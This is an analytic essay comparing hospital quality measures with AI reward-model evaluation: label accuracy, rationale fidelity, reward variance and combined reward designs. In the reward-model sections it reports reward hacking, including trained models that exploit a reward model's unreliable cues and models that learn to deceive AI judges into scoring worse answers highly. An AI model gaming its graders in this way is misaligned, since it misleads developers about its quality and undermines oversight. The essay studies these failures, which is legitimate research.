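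Most measures also cover only a small part of the care. Rubin, Pronovost and Diette (2001), in *The advantages and disadvantages of process-based measures of health care quality*, give the example of asthma. Good care includes the right drugs, regular check-ups, teaching patients to manage their illness, and helping them avoid triggers. But an assessor may only be able to check whether a pharmacy dispensed certain drugs, because doctors rarely write down what they taught a patient. A clinic could do well on that measure while neglecting the other parts of asthma care.

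Chance and differences between patients also limit the correlation. If half of the variation in hospitals' death rates were chance, even a perfect measure of quality could explain no more than half of the variation, and the 6% that Bradley and colleagues found would be 12% of the real differences. Parast and colleagues simulated what happens when a study fails to record something that affects both treatment and survival. With a fairly modest factor of this kind, the chance of detecting a real effect fell from 86% to 53%, and the chance of finding an effect that didn't exist rose from 5% to 13%.

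Parast and colleagues conclude that one observational study that found no correlation is unlikely to be stronger evidence than a series of randomised trials. They are right about the treatments, and no hospital should stop prescribing beta blockers because of Bradley and colleagues' 6% figure. Their argument is a weaker defence of the scores. If a ten-point difference in prescribing changes mortality by 0.12 points, a patient choosing between two hospitals can safely ignore that difference, unless the score also reflects something else about the hospitals.

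### A cause of good outcomes or a sign of a good hospital

The score probably reflects more than the effects of the measured treatments. In *Hospital Performance Measures and Quality of Care*, Werner, Bradlow and Asch (2008) give two reasons why high-scoring hospitals might have lower mortality. The measured treatments might prevent deaths directly, or hospitals that give them reliably might also do other, unmeasured things well. To separate the two, the researchers used clinical studies of each treatment to predict how much one-year mortality should differ between high-scoring and low-scoring hospitals, then compared the predictions with the observed differences.

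For most of the heart attack measures, the observed difference was about three times as large as predicted. The pneumonia difference was also larger than predicted, while the heart failure result was not statistically significant. If the predictions are right, only about a third of the heart attack difference came from the measured treatments. The rest came from unmeasured care, or perhaps from differences between patients that the risk adjustment missed.

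A score can be more useful for choosing a hospital than for improving one. Suppose mortality is 0.9 points lower at one hospital than at another, and the measured treatments account for 0.3 of those points. If unmeasured care accounts for the rest, a patient who chooses the better hospital gets the full 0.9-point benefit. But if the worse hospital copies only the measured treatments, its mortality falls by just 0.3 points. Its score would then match the better hospital's, so patients could no longer use it to tell the two apart. Paying hospitals for high scores encourages this copying.

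Peterson and colleagues' data contain another sign that process scores partly reflect unmeasured care. Hospitals that more often prescribed the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel at discharge had fewer deaths in hospital, with a correlation of −0.36. The measure counted only patients who survived to discharge, so these prescriptions can't have prevented the deaths. Some patients may have started the drug earlier in their stay, but Peterson and colleagues suggest that adopting new treatments quickly is also a sign of a well-run hospital. Use of beta blockers, which were also proven but older, had almost no correlation with deaths in hospital.

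It is less clear what the unmeasured care consists of. *What Distinguishes Top-Performing Hospitals in Acute Myocardial Infarction* (2011), a qualitative study, found that the best hospitals had an organisational culture that supported better heart attack care, and concluded that protocols alone may not be enough. The study was designed to generate hypotheses and couldn't test whether the culture caused the low mortality.

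### Ambulances that prefer different hospitals

All these comparisons could be misleading if high-scoring hospitals treat healthier or sicker patients than the records show. Doyle and colleagues reduced this problem by studying emergencies in which the choice of hospital depended partly on which ambulance came. Many American areas have several ambulance companies, and dispatchers may assign them in rotation or send whichever is nearest. Each company tends to favour particular hospitals. An earlier study looked at New York City patients who lived in the same postcode as a public hospital. Of those picked up by fire department ambulances, 64% went to the public hospital, compared with 29% of those picked up by private non-profit ambulances.

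For each patient, Doyle and colleagues calculated the average process score of the hospitals where the patient's ambulance company took its other patients. They used this average to isolate the part of the hospital's score that depended on the ambulance company, then estimated how that part affected the patient's survival. They compared patients from the same postcode who were picked up from a similar kind of place, such as a home or a nursing home. The main sample had 546,700 Medicare admissions from 2008 to 2012 for 29 conditions that usually require immediate care.

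The table shows the estimated effect, in percentage points, of going to a hospital whose process score was two standard deviations (about ten points) higher.

| Outcome | Ordinary regression | Ambulance method | 95% margin of error for the ambulance method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | −0.68 | −0.35 | ±1.4 |
| Death within 30 days | −0.35 | −1.4 | ±1.6 |
| Death within a year | −0.42 | −3.8 | ±2.7 |

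About 37% of these patients died within a year, so a reduction of 3.8 percentage points prevents roughly one death in ten. The estimate is nine times the one from ordinary regression. Doyle and colleagues had expected a larger estimate if high-scoring hospitals treat patients who are sicker than their records show, because those patients' deaths would hide some of the benefit in an ordinary regression. The ambulance method also measures the effect only on patients whose hospital depended on which ambulance picked them up, and these patients may differ from the rest.

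The true effect could be anywhere from about 1 to 6.5 points, so the study is better evidence that high-scoring hospitals save lives than of how many they save. Care in the ambulance is unlikely to explain the effect. Ambulance companies that favoured high-scoring hospitals also used advanced life support more often, but Doyle and colleagues adjusted for this, and their earlier work had found that the effects of ambulance assignment appeared over longer periods, not on the first day. The results may not apply to planned operations or long-term illness.

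Doyle and colleagues' study provides strong evidence on whether process scores are a cause or a marker of better outcomes, though they don't present it as a test of that question. The seven measures concerned only heart attacks, pneumonia and heart failure, yet many of the patients had other emergencies, such as strokes, poisoning and broken thigh bones. The results were broadly similar when the researchers left out patients with the measured conditions. Since giving aspirin to heart attack patients can't help somebody with a broken leg, high scores must partly reflect other strengths of the hospital, unless the ambulance comparison is itself biased.

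The study also found that process scores added information to outcome measures. After accounting for hospitals' mortality, readmission and patient satisfaction scores, a ten-point higher process score still predicted a one-year death rate 3.4 points lower. The closure study by Chandra and colleagues did not test this because it covered only outcomes and resource use.

Kahn, Tisnado and colleagues (2007), in *Does Ambulatory Process of Care Predict Health-Related Quality of Life Outcomes*, checked the outpatient care of 963 people with heart disease, lung disease or diabetes against 120 criteria. Sicker patients received more of the recommended care, which can make good care look harmful. To avoid this bias, the researchers used differences between the 39 medical groups that treated the patients. Moving a patient from poor care to care as good as the best quarter's corresponded to a gain of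 4.24 points on a physical health scale. The average patient lost 1.2 points on that scale over the study.

That estimate is reliable only if the medical groups affect health solely through the care that the criteria cover. If better groups also help their patients in unmeasured ways, the estimate counts that help as an effect of the 120 criteria. Werner and colleagues found the same problem with hospitals, though it is smaller with 120 criteria than with seven.

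### When survival affects the process score

Recent studies report some strong associations between quality indicators and survival, but how researchers define the indicators can account for part of that strength. *Association between quality of care indicators and clinical outcomes* (2025) followed about 8,600 Swedish patients who received a new heart valve through a catheter. After adjustment, 16 of the 20 testable indicators predicted survival at one year. Apart from surviving the hospital stay, the strongest predictor was avoiding a blocked coronary artery, which was associated with an 88% lower death rate. Avoiding new dialysis and avoiding a stroke were each associated with a 75% lower rate.

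These indicators measure outcomes rather than processes. We would expect patients who have a stroke in hospital to be more likely to die in the following year, so this finding is little help in judging whether a checklist of recommended actions works. Two indicators of what clinicians did, calculating a standard risk score and prescribing a single anti-clotting drug at discharge, did not predict one-year survival.

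Death can also lower a process score directly. *Impact of adherence to quality indicators and effects of targeted treatment* (2025) examined 495 bloodstream infections with the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. In 2022, the median quality score was 9 for survivors and 7 for patients who died. But patients who die early cannot meet some indicators, such as completing a long course of intravenous antibiotics. For individual indicators that take time, the researchers therefore compared only patients still alive on a set day, such as day 10 for the length of treatment in uncomplicated cases. Scores tended to rise between 2019 and 2023. Hospital mortality fell from 28.8% to 22.7% over the same period, but that drop could easily be due to chance.

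A badly defined measure can reward poor care. *Hospital-level compliance with the commission on cancer's quality of care measures* describes an American measure for a type of lung cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes. Doctors complied if they did not begin with surgery, so a patient who received no treatment counted as a success. Untreated patients made up 16.4% of eligible patients, and compliance was associated with much worse survival. For six of the other seven measures, patients whose care complied lived longer, but hospitals with high compliance did not consistently have better survival.

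### Watching surgeons operate

A checklist records whether clinicians did something, but rarely how well they did it. In 2013 John Birkmeyer and colleagues published a study that measured skill directly. Twenty weight-loss surgeons in Michigan each submitted a video of themselves doing a keyhole gastric bypass. At least ten other surgeons, who did not know who was operating, rated each video on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8.

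Birkmeyer and colleagues compared the ratings with the results of more than 10,000 operations in a statewide register. Complications followed 14.5% of operations by the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons and 5.2% of those by the highest-rated quarter. The death rates were 0.26% and 0.05%. These differences are far larger than those Werner and Bradlow found between hospitals, although the comparison is inexact because the studies cover different kinds of care.

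Surgical skill had two advantages over the hospital checklists as a predictor. Skill still varied widely among surgeons, while hospitals' checklist scores were converging near 100. The raters also watched the part of care most likely to cause complications, including how gently the surgeon handled tissue.

Twenty surgeons is a small sample, and each chose which video to send. Skilled surgeons may also have better teams, or be better at deciding when to operate, so the ratings could predict complications partly because they track these other advantages. Training a low-rated surgeon to handle tissue more gently might therefore prevent fewer complications than the comparison suggests. Even so, the study is good evidence that expert judgment of a process can predict outcomes well, and that the weak results for checklists don't apply to every way of assessing process.

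### Reviewers who disagree and reviewers who know the ending

Expert judgment also has weaknesses. In 1973 Robert Brook and Francis Appel used five methods to review the care of the same 296 patients, who had urinary infections, high blood pressure or ulcers. The share of patients judged to have received adequate care ranged from 1.4% (4 patients) to 63.2% (187 patients), depending on the method. The strictest method checked the process of care against a list of explicit criteria.

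The disagreement was between methods. Reviewers who use the same explicit list can agree closely. When pairs of nurses in Kahn and colleagues' study checked the same records against the same criteria, their agreement was 0.87 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But this shows only that the nurses applied the list consistently. If a list includes tests that make no difference to patients, reviewers who apply it consistently will all fail a good doctor who skips those tests.

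A case's outcome can also sway reviewers' judgment of the care. In 1991 Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney tested this on 112 anaesthetists, using 21 real cases in which patients had been harmed. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Each anaesthetist saw only one version of a case and judged whether the care had been appropriate.

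The severity of the injury affected the ratings in 15 of the 21 cases. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one reduced the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28. The care was the same in both versions, so its quality can't explain any of the difference.

Because of this bias, reviewers may mark down the care of patients who died, and their ratings will then predict death even if the care had nothing to do with it. Studies that rely on judgment therefore need to hide the outcome from the reviewers. In Birkmeyer and colleagues' study, raters judged a recording of one operation without knowing who the surgeon was, so the surgeon's complication rate could hardly have influenced them. Explicit checklists are less vulnerable because the reviewer's opinion of the case doesn't change whether the patient received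 aspirin.

### The four-hour antibiotic target

A process measure that predicts good outcomes can still cause harm when it becomes a target. Medicare's original pneumonia measures included whether patients received antibiotics soon after arriving at hospital, and for several years the limit was four hours. The target came from observational studies in which older patients who received antibiotics earlier were less likely to die.

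Doctors often can't be sure within four hours that a patient has pneumonia, because breathlessness may come from heart failure and an early chest X-ray can be unclear. The measure covered only patients whose final diagnosis was pneumonia. Waiting for more tests could therefore lower a hospital's score if the patient did have pneumonia, but giving unnecessary antibiotics to a patient with heart failure didn't lower it.

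Manreet Kanwar and colleagues compared patients admitted with a diagnosis of pneumonia in 2003, before the four-hour rule, with those admitted in 2005, after it. The share who received antibiotics within four hours rose from 53.8% to 65.8%. But the share whose final diagnosis was still pneumonia fell from 75.9% to 58.9%.

A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but the change is what one would expect from the incentive. Unnecessary antibiotics can cause side effects and encourage resistant bacteria, and a wrong diagnosis may delay treatment of the real illness, though none of these harms lowered the score. Medicare later extended the limit to six hours and eventually dropped the measure.

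## Whether sound reasoning predicts better trained models

Hospitals that follow recommended treatments more often tend to have lower death rates, but most studies found only a weak relationship. The similar question for AI is whether training with scores from reward models that reason soundly produces better models. Lai and colleagues present the most striking evidence that it does, starting with two generative reward models that have nearly the same label accuracy.

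| Benchmark | Label accuracy: RRM-32B | Label accuracy: Qwen3-14B | Spurious correctness: RRM-32B | Spurious correctness: Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

Lai and colleagues used two evaluators, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to train the same model, Qwen3-8B, with identical settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs. On separate tests, the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the model trained with RRM-32B saw its average score collapse. Lai and colleagues suspect that RRM-32B often judged by unreliable cues and that the model it trained learned to exploit them.

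Label accuracy clearly failed to capture a very important difference between the two reward models. Comparing them gives weaker evidence that the difference lay in their reasoning, because they also differ in size, training data and who trained them.

### A correlation from seven reward models

Lai and colleagues then correlated reward models' benchmark scores with average policy performance on eight tests. Label accuracy correlated with performance at 0.22 to 0.38, while the fidelity score, which also requires a matching rationale, correlated at 0.92 to 0.96.

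Each coefficient is based on only seven reward models: RRM-32B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, and two further versions of each Qwen model. One version was trained on labels alone, and the other with R-Align, which rewards a correct verdict only if the rationale also passes the check. If the seven were a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals for the HelpSteer3 coefficients would be about −0.53 to 0.88 for label accuracy and about 0.68 to 0.99 for fidelity.

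RRM-32B strongly influences the result. The published coefficients imply an average of about 54.8 for the model trained with it, compared with 57.6 to 61.7 for the other six. Training started from 53.9, so the 54.8 may have been measured before the collapse was complete. This one score accounts for a little over 60% of the variation in policy performance. The last two columns of the table give the correlations without RRM-32B.

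| Benchmark | Label accuracy, all seven | Fidelity, all seven | Label accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still has the higher correlations, but label accuracy no longer looks useless. The remaining six reward models include the two R-Align models, whose training rewarded something very close to the fidelity score. Without them, label accuracy is ahead on all three benchmarks, and on HelpSteer3 its correlation is 0.92, against 0.42 for fidelity. Four models are too few to support a conclusion in either direction, but removing the other three shows that fidelity's high correlations depend on one model with poor reasoning and a bad result, and on the two R-Align models, which learned to give good reasons and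 had the two best results.

One of the four is a counterexample. Training on labels alone lowered Qwen3-14B's fidelity on every benchmark, yet the model trained with this version averaged 59.4, slightly above the 59.1 averaged by the model trained with the original. The difference could easily be chance, since Lai and colleagues give one average per reward model and no margins of error.

A further problem is that Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference rationales and judged the matches. It also had the best fidelity score on two of the three benchmarks, but it was not one of the seven, so its scores didn't enter the correlation. More importantly, it wrote the references for R-Align's training too, and Lai and colleagues chose the meta-judge for that training because it agreed most closely with Gemini 3 Pro. The R-Align models therefore learned to give the reasons Gemini 3 Pro would give, and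 Gemini 3 Pro then graded them. They may have produced better models because they reasoned soundly, or because they had learned some of a stronger model's preferences.

The policy tests raise a similar doubt, because HelpSteer3 fidelity mostly predicts how highly AI judges score the trained model's answers. AI judges grade three of the eight tests (WildBench, Arena-Hard v2 and MultiChallenge), while answer keys or programs check the other five. The average on the three judged tests rose from 47.4 before training to between 59.6 and 69.5, depending on the reward model. The average on the other five fell with all six reward models whose results are available, from 57.8 to between 53.7 and 57.2. Across those six reward models, HelpSteer3 fidelity has a correlation of 0.84 with scores on the judged tests but only 0.32 with scores on the other five.

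Approval from AI judges can be misleading. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) taught small judges to imitate a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, and then used them to train models. Two of the small judges agreed with the larger one almost equally well, scoring 89.7 and 89.3 out of 100. The first gave scores using a list of criteria, without reasoning. The second had learned from the larger judge's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The larger judge gave poor marks to models trained with the first judge and very high marks to those trained with the second.

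The answers show that the high-scoring models had learned to deceive AI judges instead of answering better, so this result is not another success for reasoning. One of them beat a baseline model about 90% of the time on Arena-Hard v2's creative writing questions, where a different AI model was the judge. Nothing suggests that the R-Align models did the same. But a reward model that learns a stronger judge's reasoning can also pass on that judge's weaknesses to the models it trains, and tests graded by similar judges may then score worse answers as improvements.

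### Choosing answers and training models

Other researchers have tested label accuracy on many more reward models, but most of those models return only a number, so they have no reasoning to check. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct reply out of four, so guessing would score 25%.

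The first comparison was between benchmark scores and scores on best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model chooses one, without any training. With 16 answers to each question and 113 reward models, the correlation between the two scores was 0.87. A high correlation is unsurprising because both tasks require the reward model to rank the best of several finished answers first.

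Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models in reinforcement learning, starting from a version of Tulu 3 8B that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. In the table, a reward model is "related" if its developers built it from a version of Tulu.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related, familiar prompts, decent scores | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
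| Related, familiar prompts, poor scores | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Related, but trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The benchmark identified the very bad reward models, some of which the researchers had made by reversing the preferences in the training data. Above a score of about 50, however, higher benchmark scores did not lead to better trained models. The nine decent, well-matched reward models produced almost identical averages, and the best average came from one that scored only 55.6.

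The highest scorer of the 17, at 72.9, was also the best at choosing among 16 answers, yet training with it raised the average by only 0.4 points. It was built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is closely related to Tulu. Both descend from the same base model and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues found the same gap in other settings. They advise developers to copy a top reward model's recipe, starting from their own model, rather than use that reward model itself.

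These results also show how much a correlation depends on which reward models are included. Across all 17, the correlation between benchmark score and policy performance is 0.72. Excluding the worst reward model lowers it to 0.21. Among the 14 that scored at least 49.8, it is −0.72, because the highest scorers were the badly matched ones.

A lack of relatedness might also explain the collapse that Lai and colleagues saw. The model in training was Qwen3-8B, and RRM-32B was the only one of the seven reward models not built from a Qwen3 model. Malik and colleagues tested reward models that return a number, so the effect may be weaker for ones that write out their reasons. Even so, we can't use the controlled pair to separate the effect of bad reasoning from the effect of a reward model unrelated to the model in training.

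Label accuracy predicts training results better when the benchmark resembles the task. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, tested 17 reward models on questions about ten cultures, then used each to train a model. Accuracy on these questions explained more than 60% of the variation in how well the trained models did on cultural tasks, while accuracy on a translated general-purpose benchmark explained less than 10%. A few very poor reward models could account for much of the 60% figure, as they did in RewardBench 2. But both figures come from the same 17 reward models, so the gap between them suggests that label accuracy's poor record is partly due to benchmarks that test the wrong thing. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes the original RewardBench as useful overall but not a reliable way to pick the reward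 model that trains best.

### Accurate scores that barely vary

A reward model can rank every pair of replies correctly and still be a slow teacher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved this mathematically. Label accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. The relevant quantity is the reward variance, which measures how much the scores differ among the replies that the model in training is likely to write:

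$$\text{Var}(r) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,(r(y) - \bar{r})^2$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model writes reply $y$, $r(y)$ is the reply's score, and $\bar{r}$ is the average score weighted by those probabilities.

Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, A, B and C, ranked from best to worst. The model writes A and B about equally often and almost never writes C. Two reward models score the replies from −1 to 1.

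| | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Score for A | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Score for B | 0.9 | −1.0 |
| Score for C | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | 0.0025 | 1 |

The first reward model is perfectly accurate, but it uses nearly all of its range to separate C from the other replies, and C never occurs. The second wrongly ranks C above B, which hardly matters for the same reason.

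In the simplest form of policy gradient, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, each update changes the log-odds of writing A rather than B by

$$2\eta\,p(1-p)\,(r_A - r_B)$$

where $p$ is the current probability of A and $\eta$ is the step size. With $p = 0.5$ and $\eta = 1$, one update with the first reward model changes the log-odds by 0.05, which raises the probability of A from 50% to about 51%. One update with the second changes them by 1, which raises it to 73%. With small steps, the perfectly accurate reward model needs 20 times as long to reach any given level.

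Razin and colleagues' general result also covers ordinary language models. Training needs time at least proportional to $\text{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$ to achieve a given improvement, where the variance is averaged over the training prompts. If the variance falls to an eighth of its original value, this minimum time doubles.

An experiment tested the idea on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model to stand in for true human preferences. One teacher used these "true" scores squeezed together without changing their order, which made it 100% accurate but gave it a variance of only 0.111. The other teachers included reward models with variances of up to 0.630, although the one with the highest variance ranked only about two-thirds of pairs correctly. The squeezed teacher improved the model more slowly than the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data,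 one inaccurate reward model even worked better than the true scores themselves.

Accuracy still mattered with longer training. Models taught by inaccurate reward models stopped improving sooner, and some could get worse as they learned to exploit the reward models' errors. After one pass, the correlation with true improvement was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.51 for accuracy on an existing set of reply pairs. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures have the same weakness as those for the fidelity score, since they come from no more than seven reward models, one of which the researchers built to illustrate the point.

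Some training methods reduce the problem. CTRL's algorithm divides each reward by the spread within its group, so training would be equally fast with either reward model in the example. But dividing by a small spread also magnifies any random error in the scores.

When a reward model returns only a win or a loss against a reference reply, as in R-Align, the variance of the reward is $4w(1-w)$, where $w$ is the win rate of the model in training. The variance is 1 when that model wins half the time and 0.19 when it wins 95% of the time. It is also low when the reference replies are so good that the model nearly always loses, and then even an evaluator with perfect verdicts and reasoning gives it very little to learn from.

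The same quantity explains why no reward model is best for every starting model. Razin and colleagues proved that the same reward model can train one starting model quickly and another slowly, because the two models write different replies and its scores may clearly separate the replies of only one. In their experiments with public reward models, the best one depended on the starting model and was not always the most accurate.

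Some errors in a reward model even help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same Princeton group, describes a case with an excellent reply worth 1, a decent one worth 0.8 and several bad ones worth −1. If the model writes the decent reply far more often than the excellent one, training with these true scores makes it write the decent reply almost every time, and it can stay stuck there for a very long time. If the reward model mistakenly gives the decent reply −1, the model being trained learns to write the excellent reply without first getting stuck on the decent one. This mistake would still lower the reward model's label accuracy.

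Shang and colleagues also ran one of the larger tests of label accuracy. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, three times each. Their modified version of label accuracy, which discounts errors unlikely to do harm, usually predicted improvement better than the ordinary version, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Improvement again means a higher score from another reward model, although a GPT model acting as judge gave similar results.

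Together these papers give strong evidence that label accuracy on a general benchmark is a poor guide to which decent reward model will produce the best trained model. They don't provide support for the fidelity score. If a reward model fails because its scores barely vary or because it comes from the wrong family, checking its reasons may not reveal the fault.

### What the hospital studies suggest

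The seven reward models scored between 72.9% and 76.3% for label accuracy on HelpSteer3, too narrow a range to predict much about the quality of the models trained with them. Hospitals' process scores had the same problem once nearly all of them approached 100. Fidelity scores varied more, from 30.6% to 54.0%, which made them more likely to predict quality. Surgical skill likewise varied enough among the Michigan surgeons to predict complications.

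Werner and colleagues found that, for heart attacks, a hospital's process score can be a sign of quality without being its main cause. Likewise, a reward model that writes good rationales may simply be more capable, and so give better verdicts on the replies that come up in training. A developer would still benefit from choosing that model, but might gain much less from training a weaker one to write similar rationales, especially if the new rationales had no influence on its verdicts.

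Lai and colleagues have some evidence on this second case. Models trained with the R-Align versions scored an average of 2.1 and 2.3 points higher than those trained with versions that had learned from labels alone, using the same starting models and the same pairs of replies. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* also reports that training on rationales brought a 7% gain on creative writing. These comparisons are better evidence of cause than a correlation, but the reference rationales contain information that the labels lack, and that alone may have improved the verdicts. For critics, the link between critique quality and results looks weak, since the better-rated critiques in Kim and colleagues' experiments brought little extra gain.

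### A study that could settle the question

A simple first step would be to train with more of the reward models that Lai and colleagues have already scored. They measured the fidelity of 20 evaluators but report training with only seven. One of the others, RM-R1-Qwen-32B, is the same size as RRM-32B and has almost the same label accuracy on HelpSteer3 (75.1%), but its spurious correctness is 32.9%, compared with 59.0% for RRM-32B. If sound reasoning matters as much as Lai and colleagues believe, training with RM-R1-Qwen-32B should produce a much better model than training with RRM-32B did.

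A convincing study would need far more reward models. A correlation of 0.5 among seven reward models would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.41 to 0.91. With 50, the interval would run from 0.26 to 0.68. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.37 among six reward models and call their benchmark a faithful predictor of training results. With only six, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. They point out that each accuracy figure comes from roughly a thousand pairs of replies, but this makes each reward model's score more precise without increasing the number of reward models.

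Each reward model would also need several training runs. When *Why2Speak* (2026) compared rewards for accuracy with rewards for faithful reasoning, results varied more across three repeats of the same training than between the two kinds of reward. A two-point gap between single runs, like R-Align's, may therefore be due to chance.

The reward models should come from several families and developers, and the researchers should use them with more than one starting model, so that they can measure the effect of relatedness separately. People, or several unrelated AI models, should write the reference rationales. Answer keys, programs or people who don't know which reward model was used should grade the results. The researchers could then estimate

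$$P = \beta_0 + \beta_L L + \beta_S S + \beta_V V$$

where $P$ is policy performance, $L$ is label accuracy, $S$ is spurious correctness and $V$ is the reward variance for that starting model. Spurious correctness is a better choice than the fidelity score here because the fidelity score already includes label accuracy. If $\beta_S$ were clearly negative, unsound reasoning would predict worse results even among reward models with equal accuracy and variance.

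To find out whether better reasoning causes better results, the researchers would also have to deliberately vary the reasoning. They could train three copies of one reward model, one on labels alone, one on labels with matching rationales, and one on labels with rationales shuffled between pairs. Like the mismatched critiques in Kim and colleagues' experiment, the shuffled rationales would show whether any extra grading has an effect. A fourth copy could learn from the reference writer's verdicts but not its reasons. If it did as well as the copy trained on matching rationales, the benefit would come from a stronger model's judgment rather than from sound reasoning.

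The main obstacle is computing time. Each of Liu, Yu and colleagues' longest runs with a reasoning judge took about 120 hours on 64 graphics processors, half of which ran the judge. At that rate, testing 50 reward models with three runs each would take more than 1.1 million processor-hours, even with only one starting model. Smaller models and shorter runs would take much less, but a collapse like the one with RRM-32B might not appear in a short run.

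## Training signals that require good results and good reasons

Developers can check both results and reasoning in training without first settling which predicts better. A verdict can be right by luck, and a revision can succeed despite a bad critique, so a reward that also depends on the reasons should be harder to earn by accident. Several groups have built such rewards, which differ mainly in how much credit they give a lucky verdict.

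### How the combined rewards work

Suppose a problem asks for the price of an £80 coat after a 25% discount and then 20% sales tax. The right answer is £72. A draft solution takes off £25 instead of 25% and charges tax on the full £80, which gives £71. An expert has listed these two faults. Five critiques of the draft lead to five revisions:

- Critique A calls the draft wrong and names both faults. The actor gets £72.
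- Critique B calls it wrong, complains first about the layout and then names the discount error. The actor fixes only the discount and gets £76.
- Critique C calls it wrong because of the layout alone. The actor redoes the sum anyway and gets £72.
- Critique D calls it wrong and names both faults, but the actor only tidies the wording and leaves the answer at £71.
- Critique E names both faults but calls the draft right. The actor acts on the reasons and gets £72.

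In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the reward is the product of a verdict score $O$, which is 1 or 0, and a rationale score called average precision:

$$R = O \times AP, \qquad AP = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k P_k\, m_k$$

Here $n$ is the number of expert points, $m_k$ is 1 if the evaluator's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match. Critique B's only matching reason comes second, so $P_2$ is 1/2 and the score is 0.25. If that reason had come first, the score would have been 0.5. Irrelevant reasons after the last match don't lower the score, so the formula discourages padding only when it comes before a match.

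R-Align, from Lai and colleagues, gives the evaluator a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and its rationale passes the meta-judge's check, and 0 otherwise.

Wang and colleagues call their method RM-NLHF. It pays a bonus for a sound critique, but only when the verdict is right:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda R_{\text{process}} & \text{if the verdict is right} \end{cases}$$

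$R_{\text{process}}$ is 1 if the critique's main points match the human critique well enough and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. An answer in the wrong format earns −1.

Critique-RL, from Xi and colleagues, trains a critic in two stages. For the first 500 steps, the critic's only reward is 1 for a correct verdict. For the next 500, its reward is $r_{\text{refine}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{dis}}$, where $r_{\text{refine}}$ is 1 for a correct revision and $r_{\text{dis}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict. A penalty also keeps the critic from drifting far from its version at the end of the first stage.

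The TAIScore reward of Kim and colleagues comes from a judging model rather than such a formula. The model reads the instruction, draft, critique and revision together. It rates whether the critique is valid, whether the actor followed it, whether the criticised aspect improved, and whether everything stayed faithful to the instruction. It then gives one overall score from 1 to 10, which is the reward.

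The table scores the five critiques under each rule, with $\lambda = 0.5$. The Qwen team's product rule, R-Align and RM-NLHF were designed for choosing between two replies, so the table applies them slightly outside their intended use. The TAIScore column is only a guess at what a sensible judge would decide.

| Critique | Qwen team's product | R-Align | RM-NLHF | Critique-RL, second stage | TAIScore |
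|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound, revision succeeds | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | High |
| B: half sound, revision fails | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | Middling |
| C: unsound, revision succeeds | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | Low |
| D: sound, actor ignores it | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.2 | Low |
| E: sound reasons, wrong verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Fairly high |

Critique C is spuriously correct. Critique-RL gives it the same reward as critique A because that reward doesn't depend on the reasons. RM-NLHF gives it two-thirds of the full reward, while R-Align and the Qwen team's product score it like a wrong verdict. But only Critique-RL and TAIScore would detect that critique D helped nobody.

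On easy pairs, a small bonus in RM-NLHF shapes the reasons as strongly as a large one. The training algorithm compares eight critiques of the same pair of replies and divides the differences in reward by their spread. If all eight verdicts are right, as on an easy pair, their rewards differ only in the bonus, and the division cancels $\lambda$.

*Judging the Justification* (2026) uses a weighted sum instead, $(O + \lambda Q)/(1 + \lambda)$, where $O$ is the correctness of the verdict and $Q$ is the quality of the rationale. Because $\lambda$ is below 1, any correct verdict scores higher than any wrong one, regardless of the reasoning. The method ranks eight candidate judgments of each case by this score, then trains the evaluator to prefer the top one to the bottom one. When all eight verdicts are correct, the ranking depends only on the quality of the rationales.

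### Gains over training on verdicts alone

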